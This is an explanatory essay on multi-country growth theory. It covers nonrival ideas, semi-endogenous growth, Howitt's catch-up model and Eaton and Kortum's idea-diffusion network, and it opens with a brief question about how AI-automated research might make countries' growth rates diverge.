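# Shared growth rates and automated research in multi-country models of ideas

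## Ideas, research and growth in one economy

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why income per person rises over decades. Since about 1990, much of it has focused on ideas, meaning designs, methods and instructions that raise productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital). In models with several countries, ideas made in one country usually spread to the others, and all the countries end up growing at the same rate, even though some stay much richer than the rest. Economists derived this result for a world in which people do the research. AI companies now use AI to speed up their own research, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition under which that feedback makes growth accelerate without limit. If a few countries own the machines that do the research,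 but people everywhere can use the resulting ideas, why would countries' growth rates diverge?

Any answer leans on a model of how research produces growth in a single economy, closed off from the others.

### Nonrival ideas

Most goods, such as computers, are rival, meaning that one person's use keeps them from someone else. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the observation that ideas are nonrival. Any number of people can use the same design at once without leaving less of it for others. Giving a million workers a computer each requires building a million computers, but, as Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once for all of them to run it.

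Romer illustrates the consequence of this for production with a disk drive. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output, and the firm does not pay for the design again. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, twice the inputs would have yielded three times the storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it means that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per worker.

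Owners can often keep others from using a nonrival good. Rivalry depends only on technology, but excludability, an owner's power to keep others out, also depends on the law. Computer code is nonrival, for example, but its owner can exclude people by encrypting it or suing those who copy it. Patents restrict only some uses of an idea. In Romer's model, nobody may make a patented widget without the inventor's agreement, but any other inventor may read the patent application and use what it teaches to design something else. Secrecy would shut out other researchers too. Romer sets that possibility aside by assuming that everyone engaged in research has free access to all existing knowledge, which is easier to accept within one country than between countries or competing AI companies.

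A lack of skills limits the use of ideas even where nobody is trying to exclude anyone. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, but training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, because the ability is tied to a person, who can be in only one place at a time. A firm can therefore have complete blueprints but no engineers able to follow them. Nonrivalry means that an idea could raise productivity everywhere, but it doesn't determine how soon the idea will do so, if ever.

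### From researchers to growth

An idea production function is an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and the stock of ideas already in hand. The usual form is

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ

Here A is productivity, a proxy for the stock of usable ideas, R is research effort (the number of researchers, adjusted for skill), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers at a given moment less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect current research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help. In Romer's example, an engineer today gets more done than one of a century ago, with no more schooling, because today's engineer can draw on a hundred years of solved design problems. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries have used up the easy finds,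 so each new one takes more work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of productivity, g. (In a closed economy this is also the growth rate of the frontier, the most advanced technology in use anywhere.)

g = θ R^λ A^(φ−1)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out, leaving g = θR^λ. A fixed number of researchers then produces a fixed growth rate for ever, and if λ is also 1, as in Romer's version, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. This is an endogenous growth model, in which a policy that moves people into research changes long-run growth. Romer acknowledged how much the result depends on the exponent, writing that unbounded growth here "is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended setting φ to 1 partly because it was convenient and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running down.

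Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, examined that history and disagreed. If g = θR^λ, growth rates in the industrialised countries should have risen with their research effort, but they had not. Jones therefore let φ be less than 1. A then stays in the equation with a negative exponent, so a larger stock of ideas lowers the growth rate, and only growing research effort can offset this effect.

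How much growth in research it takes follows from two lines of algebra. Let research effort grow at a constant rate n. Taking logarithms of the equation for g and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of g = λn − (1−φ)g

Growth is steady when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when

g = λn / (1−φ)

Neither θ nor the number of researchers appears in this result. Economists call the model semi-endogenous: people inside the economy still produce the growth through research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, and a one-off increase in effort leaves that rate where it was. The two exponents matter only through their ratio, so it is handy to define

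β = (1−φ) / λ

and write g = n/β. The parameter β measures diminishing returns to ideas. It is the number of percentage points by which research effort must grow for each percentage point of productivity growth.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates β at 3.1 for the United States economy as a whole. If research effort grows 4% a year, productivity grows about 1.3% a year (4/3.1). Over fifty years, research effort increases roughly sevenfold and productivity does not quite double. Doubling productivity takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times the original research effort.

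Here β means the ratio (1−φ)/λ, but Jones's survey and the Bloom article both use it for 1−φ alone, which is the same number only when λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that in data for a whole economy, the effect of duplication is difficult to separate from that of ideas becoming harder to find. The ratio is much less sensitive to the assumed λ than 1−φ is. In a 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues had an aggregate figure of 3.4 with λ set to 1, and they also tried λ at 0.75. That reduced the measured annual fall in research productivity (growth per unit of research effort) from 5.3% to 4.1%, which lowers 1−φ to about 2.6. Dividing by 0.75 gives a β of about 3.5, close to the original 3.4.

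### Whether ideas really are getting harder to find

The case for φ below 1 rests mostly on the repeated finding that research effort rises steeply while growth does not. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, and according to Bloom and colleagues, each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They also find that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

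Defenders of endogenous growth reply that φ may really be 1 for each firm or product line, with the number of product lines rising along with the number of researchers. Effort per line would then be constant, and so would growth, without ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues tested this on American listed companies. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell by about 11% a year on average, and fewer than 5% of the firms had anything close to constant research productivity. Listed firms that report research spending are a select group, and sales are a rough measure of ideas. Companies may also have shifted their research towards defending market positions, which would lower the measured return even if ideas had not become scarcer. Still, the firm-level explanation requires constant research productivity, which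 is rare in these data, so the semi-endogenous version looks like the better description of research done by people.

### Balanced growth and the road to it

On a balanced growth path, every variable grows at its own constant rate. The formula g = n/β describes only such a path. Away from it, the equation for the growth rate of g shows that growth slows when βg is larger than n and speeds up when βg is smaller. The growth rate of a single economy therefore moves towards n/β from either side.

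If a government permanently doubles the share of the workforce in research, starting from the 1.3% path above and with λ equal to 1, productivity growth immediately jumps to 2.6%. As productivity rises faster, new ideas become harder to find, and growth slows. A formula in Jones's 2021 survey implies that growth falls halfway back to 1.3% in about ten years. Growth eventually returns to 1.3%, with productivity about 25% higher than on the old path. Economists call this a level effect. In Romer's endogenous model, the same policy would have a growth effect, and growth would stay at 2.6%.

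Level effects can take a long time to play out. American income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s, and in Jones's rough accounting only 0.3 percentage points of that come from population growth. A rising share of people in research contributes 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, better matching of people and resources to their uses 0.3, and a larger employed share of the population 0.2. None of these last four sources can add to growth forever. The share of people doing research cannot pass 100%, so with human researchers n must eventually fall to the growth rate of the population. At 1% population growth and a β of 3.1, that leaves productivity growth of about 0.3% a year. Machines that do research would remove this limit on n, since their number can grow much faster than a population.

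An economy may also never reach steady growth. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a version of the model with discrete periods, in which old knowledge becomes obsolete. They confirm that saving rates and research shares affect levels but not long-run growth. However, if φ is negative enough, and higher output does not raise research funding enough to compensate, a productive period makes discovery in the next period so hard that new ideas no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. The researchers chose the parameters for their more dramatic cycles to stress-test the theory and did not fit them to any real economy.

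### Two ways for incomes to drift apart

The difference between level effects and growth effects also applies to comparisons between countries. Suppose income per person starts at 100 in three countries. In the leading country, it grows 2% a year throughout. In country P, it grows 1% a year for thirty years and then 2%, while in country Q it grows 1% a year permanently.

| Year | Leader | Country P | Leader ÷ P | Country Q | Leader ÷ Q |
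|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 181 | 135 | 1.34 | 135 | 1.34 |
| 60 | 328 | 244 | 1.34 | 182 | 1.81 |
| 90 | 594 | 442 | 1.34 | 245 | 2.43 |

Country P goes through level divergence. The ratio of incomes widens until growth rates become equal again, then stays constant, though the gap in money terms keeps growing, from 46 in year 30 to 152 in year 90. Country Q goes through growth-rate divergence, and the ratio widens without limit. The two countries' figures are identical for the first thirty years, so an economist who had only those figures could not tell which kind of divergence was under way, and would need to know why growth was slow to guess what came next.

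If economies were sealed off from one another, the value of φ would provide much of that account. If φ were 1, any lasting difference in research effort would cause a lasting difference in growth rates, and a country with half the leader's researchers would end up like Q. If φ were below 1 and β were the same everywhere, a smaller research sector would lower a country's income but not its long-run growth rate, as long as its research effort grew as fast as the leader's, and the country would end up like P. Growth rates would then differ permanently only if research effort kept growing faster in one country than in another.

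Jones warns against applying the formula to one country at a time, because essentially every country eventually benefits from ideas created elsewhere. Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only on the ideas of their own researchers, and the growth rates of Kenya, Japan and France are not mainly determined by each country's population growth. The n that matters for long-run growth is therefore the growth of research effort across all the countries whose ideas circulate. A country with few researchers of its own depends on how quickly it can adopt ideas from the others.

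## How copying from the frontier gives countries the same growth rate

Howitt (2000), in *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, built a model in which adoption makes countries' growth rates converge. Countries don't trade goods, and workers and capital don't move between them, so only ideas cross borders. Each economy has many sectors, each with one product and its own level of productivity, and the country's productivity A is the average across them. The frontier, A_max, is the highest productivity any sector in the world has reached. It grows at rate g, which a small country cannot noticeably influence.

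Firms do research to replace a sector's existing product with a better one. They succeed at random times, on average in a share σ of the sectors each year. (Howitt writes this rate as λn, where n is research spending per sector and λ is the productivity of that spending.) A success raises the sector to A_max, however outdated the product it replaces. This extends Romer's assumption of free access to knowledge from one country to the whole world, since anyone who does research can build on the best technology in use anywhere.

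Countries have free access to frontier technology but must spend money to use it. Howitt measures n relative to A_max, on the grounds that more advanced technology costs more to master. A country therefore has to raise its research spending as fast as the frontier advances just to keep σ constant.

### The catch-up equation

Over a year, the sectors that innovate rise on average from A to A_max, and they make up a share σ of the economy. The country's productivity therefore changes by

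dA/dt = σ(A_max − A)

This makes σ the country's catch-up rate, the share of its gap to the frontier that it closes per year. Let a be relative productivity, A/A_max. Its growth rate is the growth rate of A minus that of A_max. Dividing the equation above by A gives σ(1−a)/a for the growth rate of A, and A_max grows at g. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by a gives

da/dt = σ(1−a) − ag

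The term σ(1−a) is the ground that the country gains by adopting frontier ideas, and ag is the ground it loses as the frontier moves on. The two balance when

a* = σ / (σ+g)

If the frontier grows 2% a year, a country with σ at 2% ends up with half the frontier's productivity (2/4), and a country with σ at 6% ends up with three quarters (6/8). No country fully catches up, however much research it does, because some of its sectors will always have gone years without an innovation. Countries in this model have low productivity because many of their products are old. The average sector last innovated 50 years ago (1/0.02) if σ is 2%, and about 17 years ago if σ is 6%.

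### Why the growth rates become equal

If productivity at the frontier is 100, the country at 50 closes 2% of a 50-point gap each year, gaining 1 point, or 2% of its own productivity. The country at 75 closes 6% of a 25-point gap, gaining 1.5 points, which is also 2% of its own productivity. The second country innovates three times as often, but each innovation adds a third as much in percentage terms because it replaces technology that is less out of date.

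A country that grows more slowly than the frontier falls further behind, so each adoption becomes a bigger jump. Its growth rate rises until it matches g, and then the gap stops widening. Howitt notes in *Endogenous Growth, Productivity and Economic Policy* (2004) that the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". The country's growth rate reaches g for any σ above zero, but with a lower σ the country has to fall further behind first.

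All of this depends on the assumption that an innovation takes a sector to the frontier. In earlier models, including one by Howitt and Philippe Aghion, each innovation raised productivity by a fixed percentage. Growth would then be proportional to σ, so a country that innovated three times as often would grow three times as fast for ever. Howitt rejects the fixed percentage because it leaves out what an innovator learns from discoveries made in other sectors. The precise form of his equation matters less. Acemoglu's (2024) lecture slides, *14.452 Economic Growth*, use a different equation, in which a given amount of spending on technology yields more the further behind a country is, and all countries still grow at g.

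The catch-up equation also takes g as given. Endogenous theory assumes that φ is 1, while semi-endogenous theory assumes that it is less than 1. This difference affects how the frontier grows but not how a small follower keeps up with it.

### One country after its catch-up rate rises

Suppose a country starts at half the frontier's productivity, with g and σ both at 2%. In year 0 its government makes research more profitable, and σ jumps to 6% and stays there.

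| Year | Frontier | Country without the change | Country with the change | a | Growth rate with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 102 | 51 | 53 | 0.52 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 104 | 52 | 56 | 0.54 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 106 | 53 | 59 | 0.55 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 108 | 54 | 62 | 0.57 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 111 | 55 | 64 | 0.58 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 122 | 61 | 78 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 149 | 75 | 104 | 0.70 | 2.6% |
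| 30 | 182 | 91 | 133 | 0.73 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 272 | 136 | 203 | 0.75 | 2.0% |

Growth triples at once, because the country now closes 6% of the gap each year and the gap is still as large as before. As the gap narrows, each innovation adds less, and growth falls back towards 2%. The distance between a and its new steady state shrinks at a rate of σ+g, here 8% a year, so it halves about every nine years. After fifty years the country is growing at 2% again, with productivity about 49% higher than it would otherwise have been.

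A country adjusts more slowly to a fall in σ than to a rise. If σ fell from 2% to 0.5%, growth would drop immediately to 0.5% and then recover at a pace set by σ+g, which would be only 2.5% a year. Sixty years later, the country would still be growing at just 1.4%. In this very slow case of level divergence, it would end up at a fifth of the frontier's productivity, growing at 2% like everyone else.

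### What happens to growth policy

In Howitt's closed-economy version of the model, innovators can draw only on their own country's best technology, which advances in proportion to σ. If growth were 2% with σ at 2%, the same rise in σ to 6% would raise growth to 6% permanently. Productivity would then rise twentyfold in fifty years, compared with fourfold in the open economy of the table.

Howitt shows that this correspondence is general. Any change in a country's circumstances that would raise its long-run growth rate if it were closed will raise its relative productivity if it is open, and vice versa. In his Proposition 1, steady-state relative productivity rises with the share of output the country invests, the productivity of its research and its subsidies to research. It falls when world growth rises, since a faster frontier pulls further ahead of a country with a given σ. "Subsidy"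 here covers every policy or distortion that directly affects the reward to innovation, and it can be negative.

In the open economy, extra research has only a level effect even if ideas don't get harder to find, because the country's research has little influence on how fast the frontier moves. Howitt concludes that a relatively small country such as Canada can't change its long-run growth rate, though it can do a good deal about how far it is behind the frontier. The United States, however, does enough of the world's research to affect g.

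Irmen (2008) finds the same correspondence in *Cross-Country Income Differences and Technology Diffusion in a Competitive World*, using a different model in which competitive firms innovate and no country can use everything known at the frontier. The national characteristics that determine income levels in his open economy determine growth rates in the closed one. A country that isolates itself falls permanently behind, and he gives China's isolation from the fifteenth century onwards as an example.

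### How capital enters the income gap

Income per person depends on machines and buildings as well as on productivity. In Howitt's model, a country's income per person relative to the frontier is

y = a k^α

where k is capital per worker divided by the country's productivity A, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In the long run, k settles at the level where investment just offsets depreciation, population growth and the growth of productivity. With k constant, income per person grows at the same rate as A, so once productivity growth is equal across countries, income growth is too.

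The investment rate then affects only the level of income. If α is 1/3, steady-state income is proportional to the square root of the share of output that a country invests, for a given value of a. A country with a = 0.75 that invests 20% of its output would be about 2.1 times as rich as one with a = 0.50 that invests 10%. The difference in productivity contributes a factor of 1.5, and the difference in capital contributes a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2).

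In practice the two factors move together. A higher investment rate raises output and the profit that a successful innovator can earn, and it lowers the interest rate at which firms discount that profit. Both effects encourage research, which raises σ and hence a, so higher investment raises income by more than it would through the capital stock alone. A research subsidy, by contrast, does not change k in the long run. Capital at first lags behind the faster growth of productivity, so k dips and then recovers.

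### Countries that do no research

If subsidies, investment or the productivity of research are low enough, no firm in a country finds research worth its cost. Then σ is zero, the catch-up equation reduces to da/dt = −ag, and relative productivity falls towards zero. The country's own productivity stays constant, and once its capital stock has adjusted, its income per person stops growing. Countries that do research end up growing at the same rate while the others stagnate, a pattern economists call club convergence.

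Long-run growth changes abruptly when σ reaches zero. A country with σ at 0.1% would, after a very long time, grow at 2% a year with about a twentieth of the frontier's productivity, while a country with σ at zero would never grow.

This is plainly wrong as a claim about laboratories. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, note that in 1996 five countries accounted for over 80% of the world's formal research spending and eleven for over 95%. They argue for a broader meaning of research because much technological knowledge is tacit or specific to local conditions. A firm that wants to use a foreign method therefore has to invest in mastering and adapting it, and that investment counts as research in the model even if no scientist is involved.

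Even with the broader meaning, they call the prediction of complete stagnation "counterfactual". Income per person in Africa, the poorest group in their historical data, rose by 60% between 1950 and 1998, or about 1% a year. Their revised model adds the assumption that adoption takes skills that are harder for a country to supply the further it is from the frontier. Countries then sort into three groups. Those that carry out modern research and those that only adapt foreign methods all grow at g, with a gap between the two groups that widens but eventually stabilises. The least skilled countries keep growing, but at a permanently lower rate despite copying.

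Irmen's model has a similar trap, which a country escapes only if its human capital (the skills of its workforce) reaches a minimum level. Irmen cites a study of 84 countries by Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel that put the threshold at an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Countries below it were not expected to catch up with American productivity growth over the following 35 years.

### Evidence for parallel growth paths

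Howitt was responding to economists who believed that cross-country data had discredited endogenous growth theory. The first endogenous growth models treated each country in isolation, which implied that countries with different policies would grow at different rates. In Robert Solow's rival 1956 model, technology improves at a rate g that the model takes as given, and capital accumulates with diminishing returns. If every country shares the same technology, all of them grow at g in the long run, and their saving and population growth determine how rich they are.

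Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, tested Solow's model on data from 1960 to 1985 for up to 98 countries. (This is David Romer, not the Paul Romer known for his work on nonrival ideas.) In a sample of 75 countries, investment and population growth accounted for 59% of the variation in income per working-age person. However, this fit required α to be 0.59, while capital's share of income suggests about a third. With α set to a third, the model accounted for only 28% of the variation. Adding a measure of investment in human capital raised this to about 80%, with more plausible parameter values. Economists could seemingly explain most of the income differences between countries without a theory of where technology comes from.

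Mankiw and his co-authors assumed the common growth rate in this exercise, though, rather than deriving it. They also assumed that a country's saving and population growth are unrelated to its level of technology. Howitt derives the same equation for income from his own model, with relative productivity as an extra term, so the equation's good fit doesn't count against his model. He also disputes the second assumption. If countries that invest more also do more research, a regression that omits research will overstate the effect of capital by including some of the effect of productivity. Frank Lichtenberg had already run a regression close to the one Howitt's model implies. Adding research spending lowered the combined exponent on physical and human capital, about 0.7 in the original study, by between 0.02 and 0.1. Howitt expected a reduction, but this one is small and leaves most of capital's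 estimated effect in place.

A second piece of evidence comes from Paul Evans, who found in 1996 that the spread of incomes among advanced countries had shown no tendency to rise since the Second World War. It would have risen if their growth rates had diverged. Klenow and Rodriguez-Clare also observe in *Externalities and Growth* (2005) that many countries have shared a long-run growth rate despite persistent differences in how much they invest in capital, schooling and research. This suggests that knowledge is flowing between them.

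These findings are evidence against models of isolated countries, but they don't distinguish Howitt's model from a Solow model with common technology, since both predict parallel growth paths. The Solow model is a limiting case of Howitt's. As σ becomes very large, a* approaches 1 and every country uses the same technology. With a σ of 50% and a g of 2%, a* is already 0.96.

The two models differ in how they explain productivity levels and in how fast they imply countries converge. Mankiw and his co-authors let productivity levels vary with climate, institutions and resources, but treated that variation as unexplained and unrelated to investment. In Howitt's model, research explains part of it. His model also implies slower convergence for a given α, because a country approaching its steady state from below is still becoming more productive relative to the frontier, which partly offsets the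 diminishing returns to its capital. Economists often estimate that countries close about 2% of the distance to their steady state each year. With a σ of 3.6%, which Howitt takes from the rate at which American companies that don't innovate lose value, that speed is consistent with an α of at most 0.6, compared with 0.7 in the Solow model. Economists can't estimate either number precisely enough for this difference to be strong evidence for one model over the other.

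Since 1870, growth paths have been roughly parallel among today's rich countries, but not across all countries. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, reports that income per person in 17 countries that are now rich grew by an average of 1.54% a year from 1870 to 1960, with a standard deviation of only 0.33 points. The five that were richest in 1870 grew the slowest, as a catch-up model would predict. But he warns that choosing countries because they are rich today almost guarantees this result, since it leaves out countries like Argentina that started rich and fell behind. Across all countries, he estimates that the ratio of the richest country's income per person to the poorest's rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990. He assumes a minimum income of $250 a year in 1870, in 1985 prices, but any plausible minimum implies a large divergence.

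Evans (1998), in *Using Panel Data to Evaluate Growth Theories*, finds a similar split. He could reject even small differences in trend growth among rich countries and among countries with well-educated populations, but could not reject large differences among countries with poorly educated populations. The evidence for a shared growth rate therefore comes mainly from countries that were in a good position to adopt technology anyway, though failing to reject large differences elsewhere doesn't prove that they exist.

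Economists also choose their models according to the period they want to explain. Acemoglu tells his students that models with permanently different growth rates would suit the past 200 or 500 years, while models with similar rates suit the past 60 or so. Robert Lucas regards the long divergence as temporary, with countries joining the group of growing economies one at a time as they adopt better policies and institutions. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes reply that two centuries is a long time to call transitory, and that a country can wait too long to join. The catch-up equation is consistent with Lucas's view, because a country whose σ dropped from 2% to 0.5% would still be growing slightly more slowly than the frontier 120 years later.

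## What sets the world growth rate when several countries do research

Howitt's catch-up equation takes the frontier's growth rate g as given, which suits a country too small to affect it. A model of several countries that all do research has to explain g as well, and g then depends on how foreign ideas enter each economy. Producers everywhere may draw on one common stock of ideas, or ideas may reach different countries after different delays. A third possibility is that a country's researchers can learn from foreign ideas but its producers can't use them directly.

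### One stock of ideas for everyone

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, assumes that producers in every country can use an idea as soon as anyone has it. Nothing else crosses borders. Productivity A is then the same everywhere, and the idea production function is the familiar one with the whole world's research effort in it:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^φ, where R = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

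Long-run growth is still n/β, but n is now the growth rate of total research effort. Countries differ in income because they differ in investment and schooling. In an earlier draft, Jones assumed that each person must learn an idea before using it, and he got the same equation for long-run income.

Jones gives every country the same rate of population growth, but his equations also work when countries' research efforts grow at different rates. World research effort then grows at the average of the countries' rates, weighted by their shares of world research, and the country whose effort grows fastest gains share over time. Suppose country 1 starts with 10% of the world's research and increases its effort by 4% a year, while country 2 starts with 90% and increases its effort by 1% a year. World research effort at first grows 1.3% a year. After about 75 years, each country does half of the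 research and the total grows 2.5% a year. After 150 years, country 1 does about 90% of the research and the total grows 3.7% a year.

With a β of 3.1, the productivity growth that these rates can sustain rises from 0.4% to 1.2% a year and eventually approaches 1.3%. Country 2 gets all of that growth, although its own researchers could have sustained only 0.3%. The country whose research effort grows fastest eventually sets the growth rate for everyone, however small it is at the start, as long as its effort keeps growing faster. With human researchers, that requires faster population growth.

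Jones counts scientists and engineers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom because he reasons that these countries did most of the world's research. The number of scientists and engineers there grew 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, four times as fast as the countries' workforces. American productivity grew about 1.5% a year over the same period. If growth had no trend, the ratio of the two rates puts β at about 3.3, close to the later estimate of 3.1 by Bloom and colleagues. Jones's statistical estimates are much less precise and are consistent with anything from 3 to 20.

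If all countries could immediately use a common stock of ideas, a country that does more research would gain no productivity advantage over the others. Yet Frank Lichtenberg found that countries that spend more on research have higher productivity. This may be partly because productive countries can afford more research, but other evidence also counts against a common stock. In *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the empirical literature, Keller (2004) concludes that no global pool of technology exists yet, partly because much technical knowledge is tacit and people pass it on face to face.

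### Ideas that arrive after a delay

In *Engines of Growth*, Eaton and Kortum (1995) let ideas spread at a different speed between each pair of countries. Researchers in country i produce a flow E_i of new ideas. Each idea improves one product by a random amount, with large improvements rarer than small ones, and takes a random time to reach country n. The diffusion rate ε_ni is the share of ideas from i not yet in n that arrive each year, so the average adoption lag from i to n is 1/ε_ni years. At a rate of 5%, for example, the average lag is 20 years.

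If P_ni is the pool of country i's ideas that have not yet reached country n, and μ_n is the stock of ideas from anywhere that have, then

dP_ni/dt = E_i − ε_ni P_ni

dμ_n/dt = ε_n1 P_n1 + ε_n2 P_n2 + …

Producers adopt an idea only if it is better than what they already use. Productivity therefore rises less than proportionally with the stock of ideas, μ. It is proportional to μ^(1/κ), where κ is higher if large improvements are rarer. A country with low productivity adopts more of the ideas that reach it, so it has the same advantage of backwardness as in Howitt's model.

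In one version of the model, a given research effort always yields the same number of ideas, so growth requires rising effort. Eaton and Kortum let research effort grow at the same rate n in every country. Each country's stock of ideas then grows at n, and productivity grows at n/κ, so κ plays the role of β. This happens even if no ideas cross borders. Parallel growth therefore does not prove that countries share ideas, because it could also come from research efforts that grow in parallel.

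If research efforts grow at different rates and every ε is above zero, the same equations produce the common-stock outcome. The country whose research effort grows fastest eventually supplies nearly all the ideas everywhere and sets the common growth rate, though productivity levels still differ because of the delays. If that country's effort grows at rate n, another country's inflow of ideas is ε/(ε+n) times what it would be without delay, a fraction of the same form as Howitt's σ/(σ+g). With n at 4% and an average lag of 25 years, the fraction is one half. With κ at 3.1, the other country's productivity is then about 80% of what it would be without the lag.

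In the version that Eaton and Kortum fit to data, researchers also become more productive as their country's stock of ideas grows. Constant research effort then sustains constant growth, as in Romer's model. If effort kept growing, the growth rate would rise without limit. The world growth rate depends on how much research each country does and how fast ideas move between countries.

### Why a connected network has one growth rate

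In this version, a table of numbers, or matrix, determines long-run growth. It has a row for each country that receives ideas and a column for each country that produces them. An entry gives the number of ideas that arrive in the row country each year for every idea in the column country's stock. It is larger if the source does more research or its ideas travel faster. With two countries and made-up numbers, the matrix could be:

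| | From country 1's research | From country 2's research |
|---|---|---|
| Into country 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Into country 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose each country starts with 100 ideas. In the first year, country 1 gains 5, or 5%, and country 2 gains 3, or 3%, so country 1 pulls ahead. If country 1 had 300 ideas and country 2 had 100, country 1 would gain 11, or 3.7%, and country 2 would gain 5, or 5%, so the ratio between them would fall. At 200 to 100, country 1 gains 8 and country 2 gains 4, so both grow at 4% and the ratio stays constant. When a country falls behind, foreign ideas become larger relative to its own stock and its growth speeds up. Getting ahead has the opposite effect.

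A set of stocks that grow in proportion is an eigenvector of the matrix, and their common growth rate (4% here) is its eigenvalue. The Frobenius theorem extends the example to any number of countries. If no entry is negative and every group of countries receives something from the rest, the matrix has exactly one set of positive relative stocks that can grow in proportion. With constant entries, the stocks move towards these proportions from any starting point. In the full model, an entry also depends on the growth rate itself, because a long lag reduces the entry more when new ideas accumulate quickly, but the argument is the same.

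Ideas don't have to flow directly between every pair of countries, as long as a chain of flows leads from every country to every other. For example, if country 1's ideas reach only country 2, and country 2's reach country 3, country 1 still speeds up growth in country 3, because its ideas make country 2's researchers more productive.

Removing entries from the two-country matrix shows what can go wrong when a chain is missing.

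| Ideas flow | Growth in country 1 | Growth in country 2 | Country 1's stock ÷ country 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 4% | 4% | 2 |
| Only from 1 to 2 | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Only from 2 to 1 | 3% | 2% | Rises without limit |
| Not at all | 3% | 2% | Rises without limit |

(These are growth rates of the stocks of ideas. Dividing them by κ gives productivity growth.)

Without ideas from abroad, country 1 grows at 3% and country 2 at 2%. If ideas flow only from country 1, country 2 falls behind until the inflow has raised its growth to 3%. Eaton and Kortum call a country like country 1, which sends out ideas but receives none, an "engine of growth" for the whole world. If ideas flow only from country 2, they make less and less difference to country 1 as it pulls ahead, while country 2 keeps growing at 2% and falls further behind forever. A fast-growing country therefore raises the others to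 its own growth rate only if its ideas reach them, whether or not it learns from them.

When ideas flow both ways, the shared growth rate also rises, from 3% to 4% in the example, because each country's researchers build on the ideas they receive and some of the new ideas they produce flow back.

### Fitting the network to five countries

Eaton and Kortum applied the model to manufacturing in the five countries Jones used. Between 1950 and 1990, manufacturing output per hour grew 7.4% a year in Japan and 2.6% a year in the United States.

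They first asked whether investment in machinery could explain the differences in productivity. In 1950, American manufacturing was more than two and a half times as productive as German manufacturing and nearly eight times as productive as Japanese manufacturing. If α is 1/3, capital alone could produce those gaps only if the American ratio of capital to output were over six times Germany's and over sixty times Japan's. In 1960, the first year with figures for all three countries, the American ratio was about 1.3 times Germany's and 1.6 times Japan's, so technology is the more plausible cause.

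The economists estimated the diffusion rates from patents. Inventors pay to patent an idea abroad only if they expect someone to use it there before it becomes obsolete, so patent applications between each pair of countries are evidence of how ideas move. The economists chose parameters to match patenting, productivity and research employment in 1988, assuming that the five countries had by then reached their common growth rate. With research held at 1988 levels, all five countries in the fitted model grow at 3.6% a year in the long run. Productivity settles at 92% of the American level in Germany, 89% in Japan, 84% in France and 57% in the United Kingdom. British productivity is so low in the model because British firms are estimated to absorb ideas slowly.

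This exercise assumes a common growth rate, so the forty years before it, when growth rates differed widely, are a better test of the model. The simulation starts from actual productivity in 1950 and uses actual research employment after that. Only the overall size of the pools of unused ideas in 1950 can be adjusted. In the simulation, Japan grows 10.1% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 4.0% a year in the 1980s, compared with actual rates of 9.0% and 5.1%. The simulation also reproduces the steadier American growth, and its productivity figures for 1990 are within about 14% of the actual ones for every country. It misses the British revival of the 1980s, when manufacturing productivity grew 5.8% a year, compared with 3.1% in the model.

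This is good evidence that countries catch up by drawing on large pools of unused foreign ideas, though the economists scaled those pools to make the simulation fit. It is poor evidence about research effort, because in the estimated model, doubling the number of researchers in a country of a given size raises its output of ideas by less than 1%. The simulation would therefore have looked much the same with quite different research figures.

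Eaton and Kortum then changed the diffusion rates. If no ideas had crossed borders after 1950, German, French, British and Japanese productivity in 1990 would have been between 30% and 40% of its level in the main simulation, and American productivity about 70%. If ideas had crossed borders as easily as they spread within countries, productivity in all five countries would have been three to five times its level in the main simulation.

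By their estimate, even the United States owes over 40% of its growth to foreign ideas. Eaton and Kortum (1999), in *International technology diffusion*, refined the model and found that research abroad is about two-thirds as potent as research at home. The United States and Japan together drive at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five countries. Keller reports their breakdown of productivity growth, in which domestic research contributes about 60% in the United States and 35% in Japan, but only 11% to 16% in Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

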